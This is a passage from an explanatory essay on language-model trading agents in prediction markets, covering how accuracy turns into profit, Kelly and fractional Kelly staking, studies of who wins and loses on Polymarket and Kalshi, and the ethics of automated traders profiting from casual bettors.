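The share of profitable accounts leaves out how much each account won or lost. If 60 of 100 users gain $5 and 40 lose $20, a seller can truthfully say that most users made money, although the average user lost $5. An agent can produce this pattern on purpose by buying contracts at 95 cents, which usually earn a little and occasionally lose everything. A win rate can also mislead. In Prediction Arena's Polymarket results, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and lost almost nothing.

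To show a real edge, a seller could publish the total profit of all accounts, including closed ones, as a share of all the money staked, after fees and AI costs. The seller would also need to state which model made each trade and compare the result with a simple rule such as backing every favourite. At Polystrat's scale, with many users running similar agents, 2,400 trades could accumulate quickly, but a hundred agents buying the same contract would count as only one independent bet.

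## Turning a good forecast into a profitable stake

An agent that forecasts better than the market can still lose money, because it also has to decide which contracts to buy and how many. *The Losing Winner* describes a small language model trained to predict whether Bitcoin's market would be rising, falling or flat the next day. Training made the predictions much more accurate, but the model earned less in simulated trading than it had before. The training rewarded correct calls equally whether the price barely moved or jumped. A high share of correct calls can hide a few large losses, and some human traders also lose money despite picking winners.

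In *When Do Prophets Profit in Prediction Markets?*, Gu and colleagues (2026) worked out which positions turn accuracy into profit. One author works for Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade. That matters little for the proofs, which anyone can check, but it matters more for the trading results.

### How an accurate forecaster loses

An agent's expected profit is the number of contracts it buys times the gap between the true probability and the price, minus the cost of moving the price. If it buys 100 contracts at 60 cents and the true chance is 65%, it can expect to make $5. A large order uses up the cheapest offers, so if the agent pays 61 cents on average, its expected profit falls to $4.

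The agent's forecast does not appear in this formula and affects profit only through the positions the agent takes because of it. Gu and colleagues give three numerical examples of how far profit can diverge from accuracy. In the table, the error is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, summed over the outcomes.

| Example | Forecast (%) | Prices (cents) | True chances (%) | Forecaster's error | Market's error |
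|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly stakes | 64, 32, 4 | 80, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 80 | 0.918 | 0.980 |
| Largest gap | 61, 39, 0 | 10, 89, 1 | 5, 10, 85 | 1.120 | 1.332 |
| Inaccurate forecaster | 90, 10 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 | 0.180 | 0.020 |

In the Kelly example, the forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market and divides $100 among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast, as the Kelly criterion prescribes for events with several outcomes. The $64 on the first outcome buys 80 contracts, the $32 on the second buys 320, and the $4 on the third buys 40. The expected payout is $8 + $32 + $32, or $72, so the forecaster loses $28 on average. Most of the money went on contracts that cost 80 cents and were worth 10, although the forecaster gave that outcome only a 64% chance.

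In the next example, the forecaster bets the whole stake on the outcome with the largest gap between forecast and price. The forecaster therefore buys the first outcome at 10 cents when it is worth 5, and loses half the stake on average. The gap on the second outcome was only one point smaller, and betting against that outcome would have earned 79 cents a contract.

The inaccurate forecaster's predictions are much worse than the market's, but it buys the first outcome at 50 cents when it is worth 60. Its forecast of 90% is far too high but, like the true probability, it is above the market price. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) similarly concludes that, all else equal, a trader's profits rise as the trader's estimates become less correlated with the market's. The agents in the World Cup test had very little of this advantage because their probabilities had correlations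 of at least 0.97 with the market's.

### Positions that reward accuracy

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they actually believe. By the main theorem, every such rule has a matching betting method that uses only the forecast and the price. This method earns a positive expected profit whenever the forecast has a better expected score than the market price, provided that trading does not move the price too much. Gu and colleagues also prove that anyone who uses an essentially different method will face some situation in which they forecast better than the market and still have an expected loss.

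For the Brier score, the matching position is 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q is the price. A negative number means betting against the event. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that each contract gains y − q. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

2(p − q)(y − q) = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)²

The left side is the profit before trading costs. The first two terms on the right are the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's, which is positive when the forecaster was more accurate. The last term is the squared distance between forecast and price, which is never negative. The equation holds for every bet, so it also holds for the average over a thousand bets.

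Suppose the forecast is 70%, the price is 60 cents, and the agent multiplies the position by 1,000 to get a useful size, so it buys 200 contracts. If the event happens, the agent makes $80, and the formula gives the same amount, 1,000 × (0.16 − 0.09 + 0.01). If the event does not happen, both calculations give a loss of $120.

An agent can profit even if its forecast is less accurate than the market price, as measured by squared distance from the true chance. A forecast of 70% is more accurate than a price of 60 cents only if the true chance is above 65%, but buying at 60 cents is profitable whenever the true chance is above 60%. On an automated market maker, the agent loses this advantage because its own purchases push the price from 60 cents to 70. It pays 65 cents on average, so it profits only if its forecast was more accurate than the original price. On an order book, the agent keeps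 whatever remains of the advantage after the spread, fees and price movement.

For one yes-or-no contract, the theorem implies only that the agent should buy when its forecast is above the price. The sizes matter when an agent places many bets. Suppose there are 31 contracts, all priced at 50 cents. On 30 of them the agent forecasts 52% and the true probability is 48%, while on the last it correctly forecasts 90%. Overall it is more accurate than the market. If it buys 100 of each contract, on average it loses $60 on the 30 and gains $40 on the last. If it buys in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price, 4 of each of the 30 and 80 of the last, on average it loses $2.40 and gains $32.

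### Results with archived forecasts and real money

Gu and colleagues tested the method on 94,453 archived forecasts for Kalshi and Polymarket events, made by 18 combinations of model and prompt. Each forecast came with the market's prices at the time, so the researchers could calculate what different betting strategies would have earned. The returns below follow from their figures.

| Forecaster | More accurate than the market? | Bets in proportion to the gap | Equal bets | Largest gap in each event | Kelly proportions, fixed budget | Full Kelly, compounded |
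|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | +38.9% | +8.6% | +8.8% | +14.6% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | +29.0% | +2.2% | −19.3% | +12.2% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | +26.7% | +4.3% | −13.2% | +11.0% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | +16.8% | +3.8% | −3.5% | +8.2% | −100% |

Five of the 18 combinations were more accurate than the market by a statistically significant margin, and all five made money when bets were proportional to the gap. This is the best evidence so far that forecasts from mid-2026 models contained information missing from the prices. But eight of the 18 combinations lost money, and results varied by prompt even for the same model. The GPT-5.5 result in the table used the most profitable of three prompts, and another lost 0.2%.

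The simulation assumed that the agent's orders would not move prices. This probably overstates the method's returns, because the method bets most where the gap between forecast and price is widest, and a very wide gap is often a sign of a thinly traded contract. In one case, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas in January, while "Yes" cost 98 cents and "No" cost 5. The "No" bet won and returned 1,900%, but a trader who wanted a thousand dollars' worth at 5 cents might have found only a few dollars' worth for sale.

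In April and May 2026, the researchers tried the method with $200 of real money on Kalshi. For 26 days, Gemini 3 Pro made forecasts every two hours, and a program turned them into orders and adjusted each holding as the forecasts and prices changed. The program completed 236 orders in 129 markets, and another 160 went unfilled because no one sold in time. The account grew to $360.67, a return of 80.33%. Exchange fees came to $26.31. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%.

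In late March, before the pilot, the researchers' agent had made $45.65 on a single Kalshi market. The contract asked whether the official figure for the US petroleum reserve would stay above 415 million barrels after the government announced a large release. The agent worked out that the official measurement would be taken too early to reflect any of the release, bought 81 "Yes" contracts at 12 cents, and sold them the next day at 87. In this case, the agent could explain that the price was good because other traders had followed the news without checking when the reserve was measured.

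Gu and colleagues say that they could not establish a reliable trading advantage, given their resources and legal constraints, and only wanted to see whether the method could survive spreads, fees and unfilled orders. The pilot showed that it could, but this is weak evidence of a lasting profit. In the archived data, Gemini 3 returned 14.2% over 9,721 markets, with a standard error of 8.8 points, so luck could explain even that gain. A few months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had seen Gemini 3 Pro lose 30.5% on Kalshi when it chose its own stakes and traded mostly weather contracts. The pilot's profit also averaged only 10 cents per forecast over 1,605 forecasts, so AI charges above that would have wiped it out.

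### Betting too much on a real edge

The theorem determines the relative sizes of bets but not their overall scale. In the table, Kelly proportions made money when the total budget was fixed, but full Kelly stakes, which rise and fall with the agent's wealth, usually lost everything. Both used the same forecasts, so the loss came from staking too much at once.

John Kelly published his criterion in 1956. For a contract with price q and a probability p of paying out, it sets the share of one's money to stake at

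(p − q) / (1 − q)

Betting this share makes money grow fastest in the long run if p is the true probability. It is also the best stake for someone with logarithmic utility, because maximizing long-run growth and maximizing expected utility both then mean maximizing the average logarithm of wealth.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and an agent believes it has a 60% chance of paying out. The formula gives 0.10 / 0.50, so the agent stakes 20% of the user's money. If the true chance is only 52%, each bet still makes an average profit of 4% of the stake, or 0.8% of the user's money. But a win followed by a loss turns $1,000 into $1,200 and then $960. That is a loss of about 2% per bet, which outweighs the 0.8% average profit. Typical wealth therefore shrinks by about 1.2% per bet and by about 70% over 100 bets.

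After 100 bets, the median account would fall from $1,000 to $292. The average across many users would rise to about $2,200 because a few lucky accounts would become very large, so an agent that maximizes expected dollars would count this as a success.

The right stake was (0.52 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 4%, and it would have turned $1,000 into about $1,083. For bets near even odds, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives the approximate growth rate as 2aδ − a²/2, where a is the share staked and δ is how far the true chance exceeds one half. Growth is highest at a = 2δ, the Kelly stake, and falls to zero at twice that stake. Full Kelly bettors will therefore usually lose money if they overestimate their edge by more than a factor of two, and the agent in the example overestimated its edge by a factor of five.

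Fees make the margin for error much smaller. Kalshi's standard fee on a 50-cent contract is 1.75 cents, which raises the effective price to 51.75 cents and lowers the right stake from 4% to about 0.5%. An agent can also stake too much by placing related bets. If it places five 4% bets on contracts that will all win or lose together, it has staked 20% on one event, even though each bet looks prudent by itself.

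### Fractional Kelly

The usual remedy is to stake a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends, such as a half or a quarter. The table shows the median outcome, before fees, for an agent that starts with $1,000, makes 100 bets priced at 50 cents, and always estimates its chance of winning at 60%.

| Stake per bet | If the true chance is 60% | If it is 52% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (full Kelly) | $7,490 | $292 | $130 |
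| 10% (half Kelly) | $4,500 | $904 | $605 |
| 5% (quarter Kelly) | $2,400 | $1,078 | $882 |

An agent that bets cautiously gives up a lot of growth if its forecasts are right. Caution is still better for most users, because the agents tested so far have rarely had edges as large as they believed. Even half Kelly, which stakes half of what the Kelly formula recommends for the agent's forecast, is too much when the true chance is only 52%.

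Full Kelly staking can lose most of a user's money even when the agent knows the odds exactly. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation that started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with a true 14% edge. Over 1,000 runs, the median final sum was $17,269 with full Kelly and $8,043 with half Kelly. But 13% of the full Kelly runs ended below $1,000, compared with under 5% of the half Kelly runs, and the worst full Kelly run ended with $18. Ziemba defends Kelly betting, but accepts the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that it is optimal only for people with logarithmic utility. Someone who dislikes risk more than that should stake less, and an agent cannot work out from the odds how much less.

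The right fraction of the full Kelly stake depends on how large the agent's errors are compared with its real edges. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives it as s² / (s² + τ²), where s is the typical size of the real edges and τ is the typical size of the errors in estimating them. If real edges are about 2 percentage points and errors about 4, the fraction is 4 / (4 + 16), or one fifth, which would have reduced the agent's 20% stake to the 4% it should have bet. If errors are as large as real edges, half Kelly is right and full Kelly produces no growth. An agent that has never shown an edge has no grounds for assuming that s is above zero, and if s is zero, the right stake is zero, however confident the agent is in its forecast.

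Betting a fifth of the Kelly stake is the same as moving the forecast four fifths of the way to the market price and then betting full Kelly. If the market price is 50%, for example, a 60% forecast becomes 52%. A developer can correct either the stake or the forecast, but correcting both would shrink the stake twice.

Tests on betting data support staking less than the Kelly formula recommends. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* found that reduced Kelly stakes beat full Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis bets. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) got the highest returns from a method that allowed for errors in the probabilities and bet much less than standard Kelly. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, most systems that use the Kelly criterion now stake only a fraction of the amount it recommends.

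Small stakes cannot make bad forecasts profitable, however. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 58 trades that its agent had considered on Polymarket. The agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Equal $10 stakes lost 10.7% of the money staked. Stakes in proportion to the gap between forecast and market price, which worked well for the accurate models, lost 55.5%, because the gap was widest on the agent's worst forecasts.

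The researchers then used ordinary code, which the language model could not override, to reject trades with stale prices, low confidence or too few willing traders. On the 42 trades that remained, $10 stakes lost 4.7% and quarter Kelly stakes gained 15.9%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 30.0%. This gain is encouraging but rests on very few trades. When Wang and colleagues added 90 earlier trades, for which they could test only $10 stakes, the combined return was 5.9% and the interval included zero.

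Even quarter Kelly can stake too much when the forecast is far from the market price. In March 2026, the same agent gave an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month, when the market price implied 34.6%. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the account and quarter Kelly 18.1%. If the true chance was 40%, the agent was right to buy, but the best stake was about 8%, and a long series of quarter Kelly bets like this one would have lost money. Unlike a fixed fraction of Kelly, a cap on the size of any single bet protects against such cases and against accidents like the 98% stake in KellyBench.

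When an agent trades with borrowed money, the stake that matters is the full position, not the deposit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of agents that traded with leverage for six months. Users set the leverage with a slider, and it stayed the same while price volatility varied by a factor of 5.7, so the same setting was far riskier at some times than at others. One slider setting accounted for 62% of all liquidations, in which the venue closes a position once losses have used up the deposit. The agents showed no skill at predicting the direction of prices, so their best stake under Kelly's formula was zero.

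## Who loses when automated traders win

When an agent wins money on a zero-sum trade, the counterparty loses at least as much. On Polymarket, where researchers can trace the money, a few thousand accounts have taken most of the profits and most users have lost. Many of the winners appear to be automated, but most of the evidence is about rule-based bots, which follow fixed instructions at high speed. A retail customer's language-model agent may well lose money alongside casual traders.

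### Gains and losses on Polymarket

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can calculate what each account has won or lost. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. A Bloomberg analysis from April 2026, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* by Silverman, Popper and Patino, found that about 69% of traders lost money. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the same trading records, which cover 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. If 31% of those accounts made a profit, the top 1% of profitable accounts would be about 7,700 accounts.

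Most of the losses are small. Almost half of the two million accounts that Silverman and colleagues examined gained or lost less than $10. But more than 100,000 lost at least $1,000, nearly twice the number that gained as much. FlowingData (2026), citing a Washington Post analysis, reports that Polymarket users lose money at about the same rate as people who bet online with ordinary bookmakers.

One person may trade through several accounts and even take both sides of a contract, which would make gains and losses look larger than they are.

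Heavy traders often lose money. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks in May and June. About 11% of them made at least 1,000 trades, and the typical account in this group lost around $140. A third of the group lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained that much.

### What the studies count as a bot

Silverman and colleagues found that bots as a group had gained $131 million since the start of 2025, and that everyone else had lost the same amount. Most bots lost money, and most of the gain went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each.

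The analysis counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in all. This definition, from Joshua Della Vedova, a professor at the University of San Diego's business school, is a crude test for software, because a person who averaged just over two trades a day would have reached 1,000 before the analysis ended.

The definition can also miss language-model agents. None of the six real-money models in Prediction Arena made more than 900 trades on Kalshi in 57 days, so all six would have counted as ordinary retail traders. Akey and colleagues' records also end just seven weeks after Olas released Polystrat, and before Robinhood let customers connect their own agents. The big automated winners are therefore probably mostly rule-based programs, and these studies offer almost no evidence about how retail customers' agents affect anyone else.

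### Late entry and cheap contracts

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a paper in which Della Vedova analysed 222 million trades. Retail traders picked the winning side slightly more often than bots did (51.3% of the time, compared with 49.9%), but they lost money while the bots made $133 million.

The difference comes from the price each trader pays. A trader who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes an average of 5 cents a contract, while one who waits until the price reaches 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents. Bots typically bought more than eight days before a contract settled, and casual traders only about three days before. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this timing and the rest to better execution, such as posting offers instead of paying the spread.

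Late buyers are right more often because the likely winner is usually clearer by then, but they pay a higher price as a result. These results therefore don't mean that retail traders forecast better than bots. No group in the study picked winners more often than prices implied. An agent that reads the morning's news and then buys at the current price could easily repeat the retail traders' mistake.

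Casual traders also lose a lot on long shots. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that cheap contracts on Polymarket pay out too rarely for their price, which suggests that retail traders overestimate the chances of unlikely events. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the same problem on Kalshi, using more than 300,000 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. The average return was −31.46% for takers and −9.64% for makers.

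Both averages can be negative in a zero-sum market because they give every contract equal weight, whatever its price. Suppose a "Yes" contract costs 5 cents and has a 3% chance of paying out. The buyer loses an average of 2 cents, or 40% of the stake. The seller, who puts up 95 cents, gains the same 2 cents, or about 2%. The two percentages average −19%, even though no money is lost overall. Takers did much worse than makers, but the typical loss per dollar staked on Kalshi was nowhere near 20%.

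Makers often profit by holding the other side of these mispriced contracts. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) followed Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts for about a day. Persistent makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. The makers bought whichever side was underpriced and held it, so more than 91% of their profit came when contracts settled and the rest from trading beforehand.

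### Skill and luck among the winners

A separate study by researchers at London Business School and Yale tried to work out which winners were skilled, using data on 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. These accounts earned profits persistently, and the money came from the losses of the majority.

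LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* compares each account's results with those it would have had if the direction of each trade had been random. Market makers, only 0.1% of accounts, and skilled traders together took more than 30% of profits. The rest, up to 70%, went to accounts whose success could have been luck. On new events, 44% of the skilled accounts qualified as skilled again, compared with the about 3% expected if their first results had been pure chance, so some traders do have an edge.

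Profit alone is a poor guide to which traders are skilled. According to TradeBytes (2026), a trading site, only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Akey and colleagues found that accounts that do well in one month do slightly better than average in the next, but they caution that this may reflect which accounts remain in the sample.

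Results from a single event can mislead even more. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that people who made one trade in Kalshi's 2024 election markets lost 55.9% of their money, while those who made more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. But the one-time traders put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris. At prices near 50 cents, that split alone would have lost them about 46%, and the same bets would have made a similar profit if she had won.

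### Adverse selection and the teleprompter operator

Some counterparties already know the outcome they are betting on. In *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (July 2026), the economist Justin Wolfers, writing as Platypus Economics, describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say. Wolfers, who once argued for freeing prediction markets from unnecessary restrictions, now warns that any market could have such a person on the other side, and that trading can break down once people realise this.

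Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out the cost to other traders in a 1985 paper. Suppose a contract is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing, and a market maker will trade with anyone. Of every 100 traders, 10 know what the contract is worth. The other 90 are casual traders, half of whom want to buy and half to sell.

If the event is going to happen, the maker meets 55 buyers: the 10 who know and 45 casual ones. If it is not, the 10 who know sell, and the maker meets only the 45 casual buyers. When a buyer arrives, the chance that the event will happen is therefore 55 / (55 + 45), or 55%, so the maker must charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, the maker can pay sellers only 45 cents.

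If 30 of every 100 people know the answer, the maker meets 65 buyers in one case and 35 in the other, so the break-even price rises to 65 cents. In general, if a share α of traders know the answer, the maker sells at (1 + α)/2 and buys at (1 − α)/2.

When 10% of traders know the answer, a casual buyer pays 55 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average. Among 100 traders, the 90 casual ones lose 5 cents each and the 10 informed ones gain 45 cents each. The market maker passes this $4.50 from the casual traders to the informed ones and keeps none of it.

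Real markets differ in how many informed traders they attract. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. These bets won 14% of the time overall, but 52% of the time in markets on military and defence events. If the prices had been right, that rate could not have been much above 35%. In one case, a US servicemember made more than $400,000 on Polymarket from classified information about the planned capture of Venezuela's president, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*.

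On Kalshi, casual traders pay for adverse selection mostly through overpriced "Yes" contracts and only partly through the spread. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million trades to compare single-name contracts, which concern one person or company, with contracts on broad measures such as inflation. Informed trading was much heavier in the single-name contracts, but their spreads were only modestly wider. Makers still earned 1.91 cents per single-name contract, compared with 0.82 cents per broad one. Takers bought "Yes" too often. In single-name markets they bought it about 61% of the time, and it won about 32% of the time, according to *Study's Finding* (Edelstein, 2026).

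Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi customers traded 888,006 contracts in a week on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a student fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bought "No". The price of "Yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. An agent that saw the price drop but found no news to explain it might have thought "Yes" was a bargain and bought it from the students.

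### Profits that need no forecast

Some automated traders make money without predicting the outcome. If one person offers "Yes" at 55 cents and another offers "No" on the same event at 42 cents, a bot that buys both pays 97 cents for a certain $1. The 3 cents of profit comes from the two sellers, at least one of whom asked too little. *Arbitrage in Prediction Markets Strategies, Impact and Open Questions* estimates that traders made about $40 million from this and similar forms of arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. A language-model agent that checks prices every 15 minutes would usually miss these opportunities because faster traders would take them first.

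Other traders have profited by changing the outcome. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can trade Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to try to push the price above its starting level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that this had happened on a large scale.

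They found about 1,600 windows that ended with an unusually large burst of one-sided trading on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in normal windows and 34% of the time when a burst went against it. Prices also tended to move partway back within ten seconds, which would be odd if the burst had reflected real news.

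Dai and colleagues identified 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. Hedging is unlikely to explain these trades, because a market maker has almost nothing left to hedge once the outcome looks certain.

The researchers picked the 821 accounts by their profits in those windows, so the group was bound to look successful there. Better evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the final minute. The bursts largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer changed which side won. The 15-minute contract had shown no detectable price effect before the change. A user's agent could have avoided the problem by choosing a longer contract, but better forecasts of Bitcoin's price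 would not have helped much.

### Do bots make trading cheaper?

Automated traders also provide liquidity to casual traders. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic quotes in 2003. Automation narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares and reduced adverse selection. A market maker that can update its offers within milliseconds of news is less likely to sell at an outdated price, so it can offer a narrower spread.

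The same reasoning applies to prediction markets. Nechepurenko (2026) goes further in *Fill-Side Non-Retail Trading on Polymarket* and says that these markets cannot exist without market makers, arbitrageurs and other professionals. Without them, a user who wanted to sell a contract early might find no buyer.

But a narrower spread solves only part of the casual trader's problem. If bots reduce the spread from 5 cents to 2, a taker saves about 1.5 cents on each contract, which does not make up for paying 85 cents for a contract worth 80. Cheaper trading may also encourage people to trade more often, and they could then lose more in total.

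The choice of venue also matters. Bookmakers often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket does not, as Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out. Casual bettors on an exchange avoid the bookmaker's margin, but they may trade with a professional every time, which seldom happens at a bookmaker. This may be why Polymarket users lose at about the same rate as bookmakers' customers, although the two groups also place different kinds of bets.

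### Is it exploitation?

People who lose to automated traders may still have been treated unfairly, even though they agreed to every trade. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation* (1996), defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that it can occur even when both sides consent and gain. He judges fairness by the price that informed people under no pressure would agree on in a competitive market.

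By that measure, someone who pays 5 cents for a contract with a 3% chance overpays by 2 cents, and the seller profits from the mistake. A zero-sum trade can also be harder to defend than the cases that most interest Wertheimer. A stranded driver who pays too much for a tow still gets home, but the loser of a bet would have been better off without it, unless they were hedging or enjoyed the bet.

Applied strictly, however, this test rules out almost all speculation. Any trader with a real edge profits from a counterparty who has misjudged the odds, unless that counterparty is hedging or playing for fun. A student who reads the polls carefully and buys an underpriced contract does the same thing as the bot, and so does anyone who makes a good short-term trade in shares. Critics of automated trading need to explain which advantages are unfair.

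Robert Goodin's *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987) argues more narrowly that people may usually press an advantage, but not against certain opponents, including those who are no match for them and those weakened by grave misfortune. Many retail traders are no match for a professional's bot, and Goodin's argument applies even more strongly to compulsive gamblers. As a teenager working for Australian bookmakers, Wolfers took a first $5 bet from a co-worker who said he did not bet. Six months later the man was betting thousands on each race and stealing from his family. Silverman and colleagues report that social media now promotes prediction markets as a source of extra income for young Americans who struggle with rent and student loans.

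An agent on an anonymous order book cannot tell whether its counterparty is a compulsive gambler or a trading firm, so it is not targeting vulnerable people. Its trade may even help the other person. If the agent offers a long shot at 4 cents when everyone else asks 5, the buyer loses less, because they would probably have paid someone else 5 cents. This defence works for an agent that offers better prices, but not for one that waits for casual traders to leave an outdated offer on the book and then accepts it.

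It also does little to excuse a company that advertises to people who are likely to lose. The company helps create the supply of weak opponents and often has enough customer data to recognise compulsive gambling.

#### Consent, poker and shares

Defenders of these markets reply that adults are entitled to take bets they will probably lose. Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, calls the statistics showing that a few traders take most of the gains "accurate — and meaningless", because other betting and derivatives markets look similar. In 2015, for example, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits. Brown adds that critics attacked every futures market when it began, and that the Chicago Board of Trade spent its first half-century defending grain futures (the same column appears in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The comparison shows that Polymarket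 is not unusual, but not that the losses are acceptable, since a critic could object to fantasy sports for the same reason.

A comparison with poker is a better defence of automated trading, because poker players know that stronger players will take their money, and few people think the winners have wronged them. But poker players can usually see who is at the table and leave if the others are too good, and online poker sites generally ban bots. A prediction-market user rarely knows who accepted the trade, and may not know that most users lose. Charles Martineau, one of Akey's co-authors, told Bloomberg that many of his students had been obsessed with these markets but were surprised by how few people make money.

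Consent carries more weight when the user understands the odds. A user who knows that about 69% of Polymarket traders have lost money, and still bets $20 on a match, has little to complain about if they lose. They would have a much better complaint, mostly against the advertiser, if they had believed an advertisement about easy income.

Share trading supports the defence less than it may appear to. Retail investors who trade too much tend to do worse than the market, but the market's general growth cushions their losses. Few shares become worthless, whereas a losing event contract always does.

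#### What the winner contributes

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about traders who know more than their customers. In *On Duties*, written in 44 BC, Cicero imagines a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that other ships are close behind. The Stoic Diogenes thinks the merchant may keep quiet and charge the famine price, provided he tells no lies. Another Stoic, Antipater, thinks he must tell the buyers, and Cicero agrees. Thomas Aquinas later held that justice does not require the merchant to speak, but that it would be more virtuous to do so.

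The merchant at least brought food, whereas the teleprompter operator supplied only information that the public would soon have had anyway. More generally, the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in a 1971 paper on the private and social value of information that learning a fact shortly before everyone else can be very profitable even if it is of no use to society. The profit is a transfer from people who learn the fact later.

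Delvecchio (2026), in *Informed Trading in Prediction Markets*, found that informed trading in Kalshi's contracts on what public figures will say made prices more accurate and cost uninformed traders money. The value of that accuracy depends on the market. A better estimate of an election or a disease outbreak may help many people, but a slightly earlier estimate of whether the president will say a certain word helps almost nobody. Wolfers estimates that about 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is on sports.

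These arguments count against strategies that depend on compulsive gamblers, on confidential information from someone's job, or on moving the price that settles a contract. They do not show that it is wrong for a user's agent to place a small bet on an open market, although a bet that is fair to the counterparty may still be bad for the user.

### If everyone had an agent

Companies that sell retail agents also defend them by arguing that professionals already use automation, so giving every user an agent would narrow the gap. Olas presents Polystrat this way. The argument depends on whether agents give ordinary users the same advantages professionals have, and on what happens once everyone has one.

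Current agents lack several of the professionals' advantages. Successful accounts on Polymarket enter early, post their own offers, and keep enough money on the exchange to wait for good prices. Access to public news does not make up for these advantages. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested language-model agents on share trading and found that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent, and that the agents earned as much without news headlines as with them.

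Copying the winners is difficult too. In October 2026, *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested a system that copied successful Polymarket accounts. The system gained about $44 in 12 days of simulated trading but lost about $3 with real money over the last six of those days, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, orders that arrive after the original trader's often get worse prices.

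If agents improve until each one gives its user an informed trader's knowledge, Glosten and Milgrom's model describes what happens as more people use them.

| Share of traders who know the answer | Maker's selling price | Average loss of a casual trader | Average gain of an informed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 cents | 5 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 65 cents | 15 cents | 35 cents |
| 60% | 80 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |
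| 90% | 95 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents |

Each new agent reduces what the other agents' users can win and makes trading more expensive for everyone without one. When everyone knows the answer, nobody will sell a contract that is sure to pay out, and trading stops. Real agents will never know this much, and casual traders would probably quit long before they lost 45 cents a contract. But early users of a good agent would still gain mainly at the expense of people without one, who are more likely to be casual traders than professionals.

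Users may still feel that they need an agent. Suppose Ann and Ben trade with each other every week, an agent costs $5 a week, and a trader with an agent wins an average of $20 from one without. If neither has an agent, both expect to break even before fees. If only Ann has one, she gains $15 and Ben loses $20. If both have one, the advantages cancel out and each loses $5. If they are going to trade, each is better off with an agent, whatever the other does. So they both buy one and end up worse off than if neither had. Either of them could avoid the loss by not trading.

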